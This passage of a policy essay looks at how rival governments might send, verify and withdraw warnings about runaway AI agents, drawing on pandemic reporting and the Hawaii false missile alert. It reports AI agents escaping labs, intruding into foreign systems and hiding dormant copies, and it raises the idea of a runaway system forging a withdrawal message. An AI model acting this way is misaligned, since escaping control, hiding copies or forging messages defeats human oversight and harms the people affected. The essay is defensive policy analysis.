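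Nobody can repeat an AI agent's escape exactly. It happened once, on particular machines, and the main witness is a company with an interest in what others conclude about it. Rerunning the model might show that it can behave this way, but not that it did so in the reported incident or that it acted without instructions.

A proof that hides the reasons for a claim can be flawed, even in mathematics. In March 2026 Google announced a faster way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to show that a claim is true without revealing why. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, reports that a team led by Keegan Ryan soon found that the same proof system could "prove" false claims, such as that a computer could break the encryption without performing any of the key logical operations. Google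 corrected the flaw in April. Outsiders could find the flaw because Google had published the proof, but a confidential warning between governments would not get that scrutiny.

People outside the classified channels had a harder time checking the warning in December. *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (Korea Herald, 2026) reported the NSA's alarming description of the discoveries. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which was a fair reading of what they could see. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even specialists struggling to judge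 how serious the threat was while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

Britain also decided for itself what to do. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately, but the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

### Why Beijing would be harder to convince

Britain and the United States have shared secret intelligence for decades, so the NCSC could receive the details securely and had little reason to suspect a trick. China has no such channel with the United States and has more reason to suspect one. In September its foreign ministry dismissed an American advisory that accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In November it accused Britain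 of smearing China "without evidence" after the NCSC predicted that China would often use AI for hacking (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

These were public accusations, which a government has reason to deny whether or not they are true. Beijing might take a warning more seriously if it were private and concerned an escaped American model, because an American company would be to blame. But Beijing would still have to wonder whether the requested search was meant to expose something about its data centres.

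A rival government can do some of the checking alone when a warning concerns a mathematical flaw. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China that credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. If Washington named a vulnerable algorithm, Chinese experts could look for the flaw themselves. They could not investigate an AI system's escape from a laboratory in San Francisco in the same way. But Washington has a good reason not to name the algorithm, because Beijing could use the flaw to spy.

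### What could the two sides exchange?

If governments agreed in advance on a minimum set of data, the sender of a warning would not have to decide during an emergency what it can safely reveal. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends recording an agent's run, the information it had in front of it, where that information came from, and how much autonomy it was meant to have and actually had. Much of this is too sensitive for a first message. The sender could start with the times, the affected addresses and what it has done to stop the agent, and promise to preserve the rest, since some of what an agent read may disappear when the run ends. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes shared formats for describing an incident, with controlled access to the protected evidence. Washington and Moscow have used agreed formats for missile notices since 1988, but no two governments are publicly known to have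 tried one for AI incidents.

A sender can also provide technical indicators, such as the address of a suspicious server or the digital fingerprint of a file. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and it lets a cloud company look for a stolen model without receiving the model. A match is strong evidence that the model is there, but any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so finding no match is only weak evidence that it isn't. Cybersecurity teams routinely exchange such indicators, so this option has been tried more than the others, though not for a runaway AI system. It also suits a receiver that distrusts the sender, because the receiver can run the search itself and doesn't have to report what else it finds.

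Chocron and colleagues tested a way to trace an agent from its victim to the account behind it. An investigator places an unusual phrase, such as a made-up reference number, where the agent will read it. The company hosting the model then searches its logs from a short period for that phrase. In their experiments, the method worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. But it depends on an honest hosting company, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. The method might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but it would be little help with a copy of a model that had left its developer's servers.

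Cryptography may eventually let a company prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each reply came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Such a proof could support the claim that a certain model was involved, but it would not show who gave the instructions or whether a copy was running elsewhere.

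A trusted third party could examine the full record and tell the receiver only its conclusions. CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research did something close to this for OpenAI, but at the company's invitation and after the emergency had passed. METR also has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss-of-control risks. The Chinese government might not accept an American group's word about an American company, so the two governments would probably need a joint panel chosen in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international body that could inspect suspected sites while protecting what its inspectors learn. No government has adopted that proposal, and an inspection that took days to arrange would be too late to catch a fast-moving agent.

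*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a centre where AI companies could share incident reports anonymously. The reports would help others learn from incidents, but anonymity makes them less useful in an emergency, when the receiver needs to know whom to call.

Indicators and a short standard form look like the best starting point for the planned US–China incident channel. They reveal little information, and the receiving government can act on them before deciding whether to believe the rest of the message.

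### The step that response plans skip

Much of the research on AI emergencies covers only what happens after someone has confirmed one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, but its framework covers only the last two. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even when detection and verification work badly, and that the catastrophic incidents the framework covers may be easier to recognise than milder ones.

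The argument is reasonable for automatic cut-offs that can be reset quickly. It is much less convincing for the framework's most extreme measures, which include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects. Under the cost formula, these measures need the strongest evidence.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation, and that there was no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments adopt a shared definition and criteria for detection. Shared criteria would not, however, give a foreign government access to the evidence behind a warning.

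There is more research on verifying treaties than on checking warnings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than twenty mechanisms for checking whether large AI projects follow agreed rules, including sensors that could measure how much work AI chips are doing. Some of the same equipment might help to find a runaway system that was using many chips, but it might not cover a small copy on a few rented machines.

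Research on responsibility for cyberattacks has a similar gap. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* assumes that investigators have already traced an operation to a state, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* focuses on who should receive the evidence. None of these works tests whether experts from two rival governments, each holding part of the evidence, would reach the same conclusion about an incident within a day.

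## Why might a government stay silent or send a misleading warning?

A government may stay silent because an honest warning is embarrassing and expensive, and nobody may find out what it knew. It might also deliberately mislead a rival, for example by exaggerating a danger so that the rival stops work. AI companies have repeatedly been slow to report incidents, but there is no public record of a government hiding a runaway AI system from another government or sending a false warning about one. Most evidence on concealment comes from disease outbreaks, where governments seem to report more when others are likely to find out anyway.

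### What an honest warning costs

If Washington tells Beijing that an American company has lost control of a model, it admits that the company's safeguards failed, and perhaps the government's oversight too. The company's shares may fall and its customers may leave, as Northern Rock's savers did. Anyone the model has harmed may use the warning as evidence in court. The details may show a rival what an unreleased model can do. Beijing may also respond by banning the company's products or treating the incident as an attack.

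Countries that reported outbreaks have suffered similar losses. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, note that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS. After the 2009 influenza outbreak, Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60%, although people don't catch influenza from eating pork. Kenya lost visitors because of an Ebola epidemic on the other side of Africa, so neighbouring countries may also urge a government to keep quiet. American AI companies might urge their government to do so if they feared that one company's escaped model would lead foreign governments to ban all American models.

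Sharing evidence can also help competitors. Indonesia gave samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories working with WHO, but stopped after learning that drug companies were patenting modified strains of the virus. An AI company could similarly worry that sharing its logs would help its competitors.

Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that people and companies in many industries commonly give fear of liability as a main reason for not reporting incidents. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opposing lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

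### South Africa reports Omicron

South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, as soon as its national laboratory identified it. Its scientists announced the discovery the next day. On 26 November WHO classed the variant as a "variant of concern" and named it Omicron, according to WHO's *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021). Britain and Canada restricted travel from southern Africa the same day, and many other governments soon did the same.

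Within days of the bans, customers cancelled at least a billion rand (about $62 million) of tourism bookings, Harrisberg (2021) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In a survey of the tourism industry by the Western Cape Government (2021), 77% of 635 respondents had lost bookings for December, although businesses with losses were probably keener to answer. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, but one hotel group told Travel News that this had no effect on bookings.

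South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, complained in *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021) that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that other countries had found new variants without facing the same reaction. WHO praised South Africa and Botswana for their openness and noted that the flight bans covered southern African countries that had not detected the variant.

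Later studies suggest that the bans came too late to do much good. Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, used 115,622 virus genomes to trace how Omicron reached England. Eight introductions accounted for more than 60% of the English genomes in the sample, and six of the eight had probably happened before the restrictions began. About 370 more introductions led to local spread while the restrictions were in force, many from countries the ban didn't cover. However, the study wasn't designed to measure how many infections the ban prevented.

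*Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) found that Canada's restrictions, which lasted until 18 December, were "largely ineffective" against Omicron. Southern Africa was the source of only about 3% of the introductions that spread in Canada before the ban, and 1% during it. Most came from the United States.

Travel bans sometimes work. Before Canada suspended flights from India in April 2021, 95% of the Delta variant introductions that spread in Canada had come from India. McLaughlin and colleagues found that the suspension cut the rate of such introductions from India more than sevenfold within four weeks. A ban can work while the danger is still mostly in one country, so a government can't sincerely promise never to impose one. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) argues that countries conceal outbreaks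 fundamentally because others can't credibly promise not to overreact.

A government that received an AI warning would face a similar choice. Blocking only the server that a runaway system was using might stop it. Blocking all of the company's services would do little if the system had already moved to a third country, and it would punish the government that sent the warning for its honesty.

### When does silence pay?

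A simple model shows how these costs affect the decision. A government reports if:

help gained + (chance of discovery × penalty for hiding) > cost of reporting

Suppose the help a government gets by reporting is worth 4, the penalty if its silence is discovered is 15, and the harm it suffers from reporting is 10. With a 30% chance of discovery, the benefit of reporting, including the expected penalty avoided, is 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.5. That is less than 10, so the government stays silent. With a 50% chance, the benefit is 4 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5, so the government reports. The switch happens at 40%, where the benefit equals the harm.

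If other countries discover the secret, they will probably impose the same bans that an honest report would have brought, so the penalty of 15 doesn't have to be a fine. It could consist of the 10 that the government was trying to avoid and another 5 for the loss of trust. Independent detection makes honesty more likely because silence no longer offers a good chance of escaping the bans.

*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models this choice more fully. A government decides whether to report an outbreak, WHO decides whether to publish what it knows, and powerful countries then decide how much help to send and how strictly to close their borders. In the model, countries with close ties to the powerful ones report outbreaks because their partners would rather help than cut them off. Isolated countries expect strict bans and little help, so they stay silent unless WHO can publish without their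 consent, a power it gained under the revised International Health Regulations.

Ge tested the prediction on WHO's published outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, measuring a country's isolation by how much its UN General Assembly votes differed from those of the United States. After the reform, notices from isolated countries increased relative to those from other countries. Notices from countries whose votes differed from China's or Russia's showed no such increase.

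More notices could mean that there were more outbreaks, or that WHO published more without any change in what governments told it. The result held when Ge controlled for outbreaks listed in a separate medical database, and when Ge excluded notices with no sign of government cooperation. However, the reform changed several rules at once, so the data can't show that the power to publish caused the increase. *Concealing Disease* offers some further support. It examined how quickly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness, as well as inability, caused delays.

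Detecting a threat may not lead to a public warning. An internet monitoring network alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002, more than two months before China confirmed the SARS outbreak. China dismissed WHO's request for information, and WHO had no authority to publish what it had heard. A free press may partly make up for these limits. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found shorter reporting delays where people had internet access and a free press, though such countries may also have better health services.

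The chance of discovering a runaway AI system varies widely. Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its own systems, as Swedish monitors noticed the fallout from Chernobyl, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only when OpenAI told it. Perhaps nobody would ever notice an idle copy on a rented server. Silence is therefore most tempting when the receiving country is unlikely to find the danger by itself, which is also when it most needs a warning.

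### The company decides first

A government may say nothing because it doesn't know there is a problem. Its companies also choose between reporting and staying silent, and they may not have told it. Observers abroad can't distinguish this from a government hiding what it knows.

Health officials often learn of outbreaks late for similar reasons. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 56 field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the ground. About 43% said fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on reporting, 39% said the same of pressure not to report, and 36% said the same of fear of economic damage. One investigator described a town that didn't want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another said provincial officials had stopped a report of an unusual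 outbreak from reaching the national government, apparently because it would have caused trouble for the head of the provincial hospital.

The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not be typical. Not every delay was deliberate. Half of the respondents said a lack of staff had a high impact, a larger share than for any other obstacle. Some officials also preferred to control an outbreak first and send the report a week or two later. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

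Companies can also use vague or narrow rules to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key, which made the encryption useless. A company that wanted to hide a model's escape could likewise dispute whether it had "lost control". Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence when a foreign government asks for proof.

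*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese emergency guidelines for generative AI that set four levels of severity and call for companies to monitor continuously for incidents. But China's AI rules are mainly about harmful content and security, and preparation for catastrophes such as loss of control is less developed. The Chinese government might therefore be as slow as the US government to learn that an AI system has escaped.

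### Warnings meant to mislead

A government could exaggerate a real flaw to slow down a rival. Suppose American companies are a few months behind in building a new kind of agent. Washington might tell Beijing that such agents escape their controls and urge it to stop training them, which would give the American companies time to catch up. This tactic is hypothetical for AI, but the exaggeration would be hard to expose because the warning could be partly true.

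Blaming a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack is also hypothetical, but governments have passed off deliberate acts as accidents involving other technology. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Washington said that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody.

The least obvious danger is that a government might send a false warning to see how the receiver responds. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew close to Soviet borders partly to make radar crews switch on their equipment, so that the Americans could record the signals. A false AI warning could similarly reveal which data centres the receiving government can search, how quickly it can search them and who gives the order. There is no publicly known case of this with AI, but the possibility gives a suspicious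 receiver a reason to hesitate before searching.

Governments should plan for these tricks, but delayed warnings are already a problem. Rules that treated every warning as likely to be deceptive would give companies and governments another reason to say nothing.

### When should a receiver believe a rival?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want similar things, but becomes less informative as their interests diverge. Washington and Beijing probably both want to stop an escaped copy of an AI system on a Chinese server, so Beijing has much less reason to suspect a trick when Washington reports one than when Washington asks it to suspend AI training.

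A costly signal is an action that an honest sender is willing to take and a liar is not. Suppose Washington asks Beijing to pause training for two weeks because of a dangerous flaw. If the flaw is real, Beijing's pause is worth 10 to Washington. If Washington invented the flaw, the pause is still worth 6 because it delays a rival. Washington gives up nothing by sending the message, so it would send it in both cases.

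Now suppose Beijing will agree only if American companies verifiably pause too. The pause lowers Washington's payoff by 2 if the flaw is real, since the companies would have to stop most of the work anyway, and by 8 if the flaw is invented. Washington gains 10 − 2 = 8 from an honest request but loses 2 from a false one, so Beijing can believe the request.

A sacrifice makes a signal convincing only if it is worse for a lying government than for an honest one. If the American companies had just finished a training run and had little to do for two weeks, pausing might lower a lying government's payoff by only 1, and it would gladly pause.

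In practice, a costly signal is more likely to reduce bluffing than to end it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 1% chance in a given month that an American model has really escaped into China, and that Washington would report a real escape 90% of the time. It also thinks that Washington would invent a warning in 5% of months without an escape. If honest mistakes are left aside, the probability that a warning is true is:

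0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

Suppose Beijing also insists on receiving the passwords the agent stole and the addresses it is using. If this cuts the chance of an invented warning from 5% to 1%, the chance that a warning is true rises from about 15% to about 48%. By the earlier thresholds, 15% is enough to justify searching the servers, and 48% to justify disconnecting a data centre. But if Beijing suspects that Washington wants to watch the search, the threshold for searching should be higher too.

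Some commitments would do little harm to an honest sender but much more to one that had made the story up. For example, Washington could promise to open the agent's logs to a joint panel within 30 days. The political scientist James Fearon calls this kind of signal "tying hands", because the sender suffers later if it breaks its word.

A warning is easier to believe when it embarrasses the government that sends it. But a government might admit to a small failure in order to hide a deliberate attack, so an embarrassing admission is weaker evidence that nobody ordered an intrusion.

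### What has persuaded people to report?

Aviation has the best record of encouraging people to admit mistakes. Pilots and others in American aviation can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA can't punish anyone and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally can't use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say it has found hazards that no other source revealed.

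The American railways copied the system, again under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI companies might be equally reluctant, since they compete fiercely and share little about their models. No-fault reporting is also designed for learning from mistakes over time. It could reveal near misses, but an escape that had already hurt someone would be closer to the accidents that the FAA excludes.

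Penalties sometimes work too. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. But only 20% of the epidemiologists surveyed by Talwar and colleagues thought that punishing people who failed to report would help a great deal, compared with 71% for training. Their answers may partly reflect the fact that they would be among those punished. Wei and Heim note that a single system rarely both encourages candour and holds people responsible. For AI, governments could combine mandatory reports of escapes with a separate, protected system for reporting near misses.

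The EU's Code of Practice takes a smaller step by including the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues note. This gives a company's lawyers one less reason to advise silence, but the company can still be sued over the incident itself. There is no public evidence yet that the principle has led to earlier reports. Governments could easily put a similar sentence in every cross-border warning.

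Promises of financial help have a poor record. The World Bank set up a fund to support poorer countries during outbreaks, but critics complained that it paid out slowly during COVID-19 and had overly strict conditions. Lencucha and Bandara propose a dedicated fund for countries that report honestly and then suffer from restrictions. In the simple model, raising the value of help from 4 to 6 would lower the chance of discovery needed to make the government report honestly from 40% to 27%, provided the government believed that the help would arrive. After an AI escape, the most useful help might be a quick search of foreign servers, which the sender can't do itself and which needs no fund.

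Governments do not always obey limits on retaliation. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that the revised rules require countries to use measures no more restrictive than necessary. But more than 30% of governments ignored WHO's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic, according to a study cited by Lencucha and Bandara, and many did so again over Omicron. Such limits would help considerably if governments obeyed them. In the model, if the loss from reporting fell from 10 to 7, a 25% chance of discovery would be enough to make reporting the better choice, even if milder bans also reduced the penalty for hiding from 15 to 12.

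The United States and China may have a better reason to keep such a promise to each other, because both have companies that could lose control of an advanced model. If either answered the other's honest warning with a broad ban, it could expect the same treatment when it later had to report an incident. Countries that banned flights from South Africa had little to fear from it in return.

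## How should a warning be raised, acted on and withdrawn?

Governments could raise a warning in stages, requesting easy steps early on, when the evidence is doubtful, and drastic action only when it is strong. Each stage needs a named sender, a reply deadline and an expiry time. Governments should also write the correction in advance, because officials who discover that an alarm is false can't always tell everyone quickly. Two published plans for responding to runaway AI systems, from 2025 and 2026, leave much of this out.

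### One alarm or several levels?

An alarm with only one level is easy to understand and avoids arguments about whether an event belongs at level two or level three. But officials may hesitate to raise it, as WHO's COVID-19 committee did in January 2020. Having several levels lets them warn earlier, but a sender who fears embarrassment can pick the lowest level for a serious event, and officials can lose time raising the level one step at a time. Senders should therefore be free to start at any level.

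The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale for loss of control, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen warning signs such as deception only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in AI products, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work and there is large-scale harm. The scale tracks evidence about AI systems in general, so it could help a government decide how worried to be this year. A duty officer who has to report one escaped copy of a system would find the scale awkward to use, because the copy might count as an isolated incident at Level 2 even though nobody can stop it.

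logogram suggests three tiers for using the US–China incident channel but doesn't spell them out. The proposal also defines an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A missing copy of a model that has done nothing yet might not qualify, so the lowest level needs a broader trigger.

The scale below is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and the times are guesses that governments would need to test.

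| | Notice | Concern | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One unexplained sign, such as a monitor's alarm about a large transfer | Two separately collected records point to an escape, or an agent has entered a foreign system | A system is running where its operator can't stop it, and is spreading or disrupting essential services |
| Who may send it | A technical duty officer | Two technical officers together | A minister or deputy, or the head of the technical office if neither answers within 15 minutes |
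| Reply deadline | Acknowledge within 1 hour, answer within 24 | Acknowledge within 15 minutes, send first findings within 4 hours | Acknowledge within 5 minutes, report every hour |
| What the receiver is asked to do | Preserve the logs of named servers | Search those servers and pause the suspect account | Cut off the affected servers, or the whole data centre if necessary |
| Lapses unless the sender renews it | After 7 days | After 48 hours | After 12 hours |

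The three requests match the earlier worked examples, in which a notice, a search and a disconnection made sense at very different probabilities of danger.

If warnings expire after a set time, a forgotten one won't keep a data centre offline indefinitely. But a copy of the AI system can sit idle for weeks, so an expired warning doesn't prove that the danger has passed. An emergency warning that nobody renews could drop to a concern, so that the search for copies continues after the servers come back online.

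The two sides would also have to agree on what the words mean. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses "emergency" for outcomes at least as bad as a major natural disaster. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as logogram notes. An official used to that grouping might take "emergency" to mean something far more damaging than two copies of an AI system on rented servers.

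### What the published plans offer

In RAND's 2025 report, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies had no consistent approach to escalation and that no clear thresholds existed for starting an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, who might be the only source if a company keeps quiet. The published list of recommendations includes better international coordination, but no alert levels, reply deadlines or procedure for withdrawing a warning.

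Gruetzemacher goes into more detail about the response. The 2026 framework builds on an earlier playbook from the safety lab Apollo Research, in which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) analysed degrees of loss of control. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as several systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. It then matches three classes of severity to responses:

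| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network restrictions |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Responses to accidents work like a stock exchange's automatic trading halts, which start during a sharp fall and are easy to reset. Against an adversary, officials decide each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might have hidden dormant copies of itself, so reconnecting the network too early could undo the containment.

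This framework justifies a class of measures when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. That resembles the cost formula without the probability that the danger is real. The framework also leaves out detection and verification and, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary at the start of an incident. An official could therefore have to choose between a quick reset and a long shutdown before knowing which the incident requires.

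Class 0 extends to measures affecting a single data centre, so it covers almost everything in the illustrative scale above. The higher classes would matter mainly after early warnings had failed. Gruetzemacher also lists the lack of discussion of international coordination as one of the framework's most significant limitations. The classes include shutdowns in several countries, but the framework has no procedure for requesting one or for dealing with a government that refuses.

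### Who should decide, and who should be told?

Technical staff can usually send a warning sooner than ministers, and they can answer the first questions about it. In logogram's example, the US State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Their counterparts would be China's foreign ministry and its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Messages could then reach specialists without first going through political leaders.

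Ministers, however, can offer something in return, such as access to a company's logs, and they answer to the public if a warning damages relations. A technician might also describe an intrusion accurately without noticing that the description sounds like an admission of an attack. It makes sense to let technicians send notices and concerns and to involve ministers in emergencies, with a limit on how long to wait for a minister who may be asleep.

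logogram prefers civilian offices because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts. China left the defence ministries' telephone link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, for example. But if an incident looks like an attack, the news also has to reach the officers who would advise on retaliation. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications too, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so an emergency message could eventually go down both lines.

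Automatic escalation leaves officials less room to stay quiet or argue. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty officials at a time played a cabinet facing criminals who used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The scenario involved misuse, but a cabinet would probably find a runaway system at least as hard to classify.

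Automatic actions are riskier than automatic messages. In June 1980, an American command aircraft took off under standing procedures after NORAD had already dismissed the alarm. Gruetzemacher thinks the most drastic measures generally shouldn't be triggered automatically, because a false positive would do so much harm. A reasonable compromise is to send a notice automatically when a company can't account for a copy of its model, and to alert someone more senior if nobody answers. People would still decide whether to disconnect anything.

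Even automatic messages may be hard to agree on. logogram's proposal is voluntary and contains no enforceable commitments, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

There is also a case for verifying an alarm before telling anyone abroad, because most unverified alarms will be false and each one may reveal something about a company's security. But Gomez and Machado argue that escalation must come early enough for other countries to help with containment. The sender often can't finish checking alone, because the foreign data centre holds some of the evidence. A notice labelled "unverified" would get that evidence preserved, and a search could wait for a second record.

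The last choice is how many governments to tell. logogram favours a channel between only the United States and China, because they lead in advanced AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. Such a channel wouldn't have helped Australia with the Medicare intrusion. The officials in the European exercises also disagreed about whether to keep threat intelligence among trusted partners or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. An urgent message could therefore go to every government with servers to search or victims to protect, and a general warning could follow once a fix is ready.

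### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, staff at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran a missile drill during a shift change. The state's official inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute.

At 8:06 a.m. a colleague telephoned the warning centre and played a recording that imitated a call from the military. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". But it also contained the words of a real alert, including "this is not a drill", McGinnis (2018) told senators on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. One officer believed the attack was real. He chose "missile alert" instead of "test missile alert" from his computer menu and clicked "yes" to confirm.

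A minute later phones across the state showed the message: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones receive the alert, and the warning centre confirms to a caller that it is false |
| 8:09 | The centre tells the counties, and the agency tells Governor David Ige |
| 8:13 | The centre cancels the alert |
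| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter that there is no missile threat |
| 8:24 | Ige passes on the post |
| 8:26 | An official calls the federal emergency agency, FEMA, and doesn't get through |
| 8:30 | FEMA agrees that the agency can send a correction |
| 8:32 | The official begins to draft it |
| 8:45 | Phones, televisions and radios carry the correction |

The cancellation at 8:13 only stopped the alert from reaching phones that hadn't yet received it, so people who were already sheltering saw nothing new. Many emergency calls failed to connect because the lines were congested. Ige knew the alert was false for 15 minutes before he told the public, a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018).

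Staff recognised the mistake within about a minute, so nearly all the delay came from having no prepared way to correct it. Officials didn't discuss which official message to send until 8:27, and drafting and sending it took the last 13 minutes. They also thought they had to consult FEMA. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that a federal inspector general found they had contacted FEMA twice, although they already had the authority to send the correction.

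Oliveira blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human error. The officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and the agency dismissed him. But McGinnis pointed out that the officer was the only one who thought the attack was real, so requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert. The FCC's final report concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

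The agency had practised its 20-step missile checklist 26 times. The drill on 13 January was meant to stop after the seventh step. The final steps covered ending an alert, but they assumed that a missile had missed or failed to arrive, and staff had no instructions for withdrawing an alert they had sent by mistake. The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the long delay would not have happened if staff had developed one in the preceding two months. Staff added the message to the menu 11 days after the false alert.

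### Writing the correction first

Chatham House argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and recommends having tools ready for particular situations. A correction is one of the easiest to prepare, because officials can write everything except the details of the incident beforehand. It might read:

> We withdraw warning 14. It was a false alarm. The server in Hangzhou was processing video for a contractor and holds no copy of the model. Please end the search and restore the account. We will send the contractor's records within 24 hours. We are still checking why our company did not recognise the job.

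In the withdrawal message, the sender identifies the warning, gives the reason for withdrawing it and asks the receiver to undo specific measures. The sender also separates what it knows from what it is still checking. Records that the receiver can verify matter most for trust, as the earlier Bayesian example showed.

The form for withdrawing a warning should offer more options than "false alarm." If the company has deleted a real runaway copy, the sender should state that the danger was real and is over. If nobody ever found an explanation, the sender should report the case as unexplained. Otherwise the receiver might mistake a near miss for carelessness, or be reassured by a case that was never solved.

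McGinnis told senators that authorities should correct an alert over the same systems that carried it. For a cross-border warning, the correction should also reach everyone the receiver forwarded the original to, down to the data centre. This requires keeping a list of recipients from the first message onwards.

A criminal, or the runaway system itself, could forge a message withdrawing the warning to get a server reconnected, a risk that Hawaii's correction did not carry. The receiver should therefore call the sender back on a known number before restoring anything. The call might take a few minutes, a delay that matters little when one account is offline but more when a hospital is.

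### One transfer, two endings

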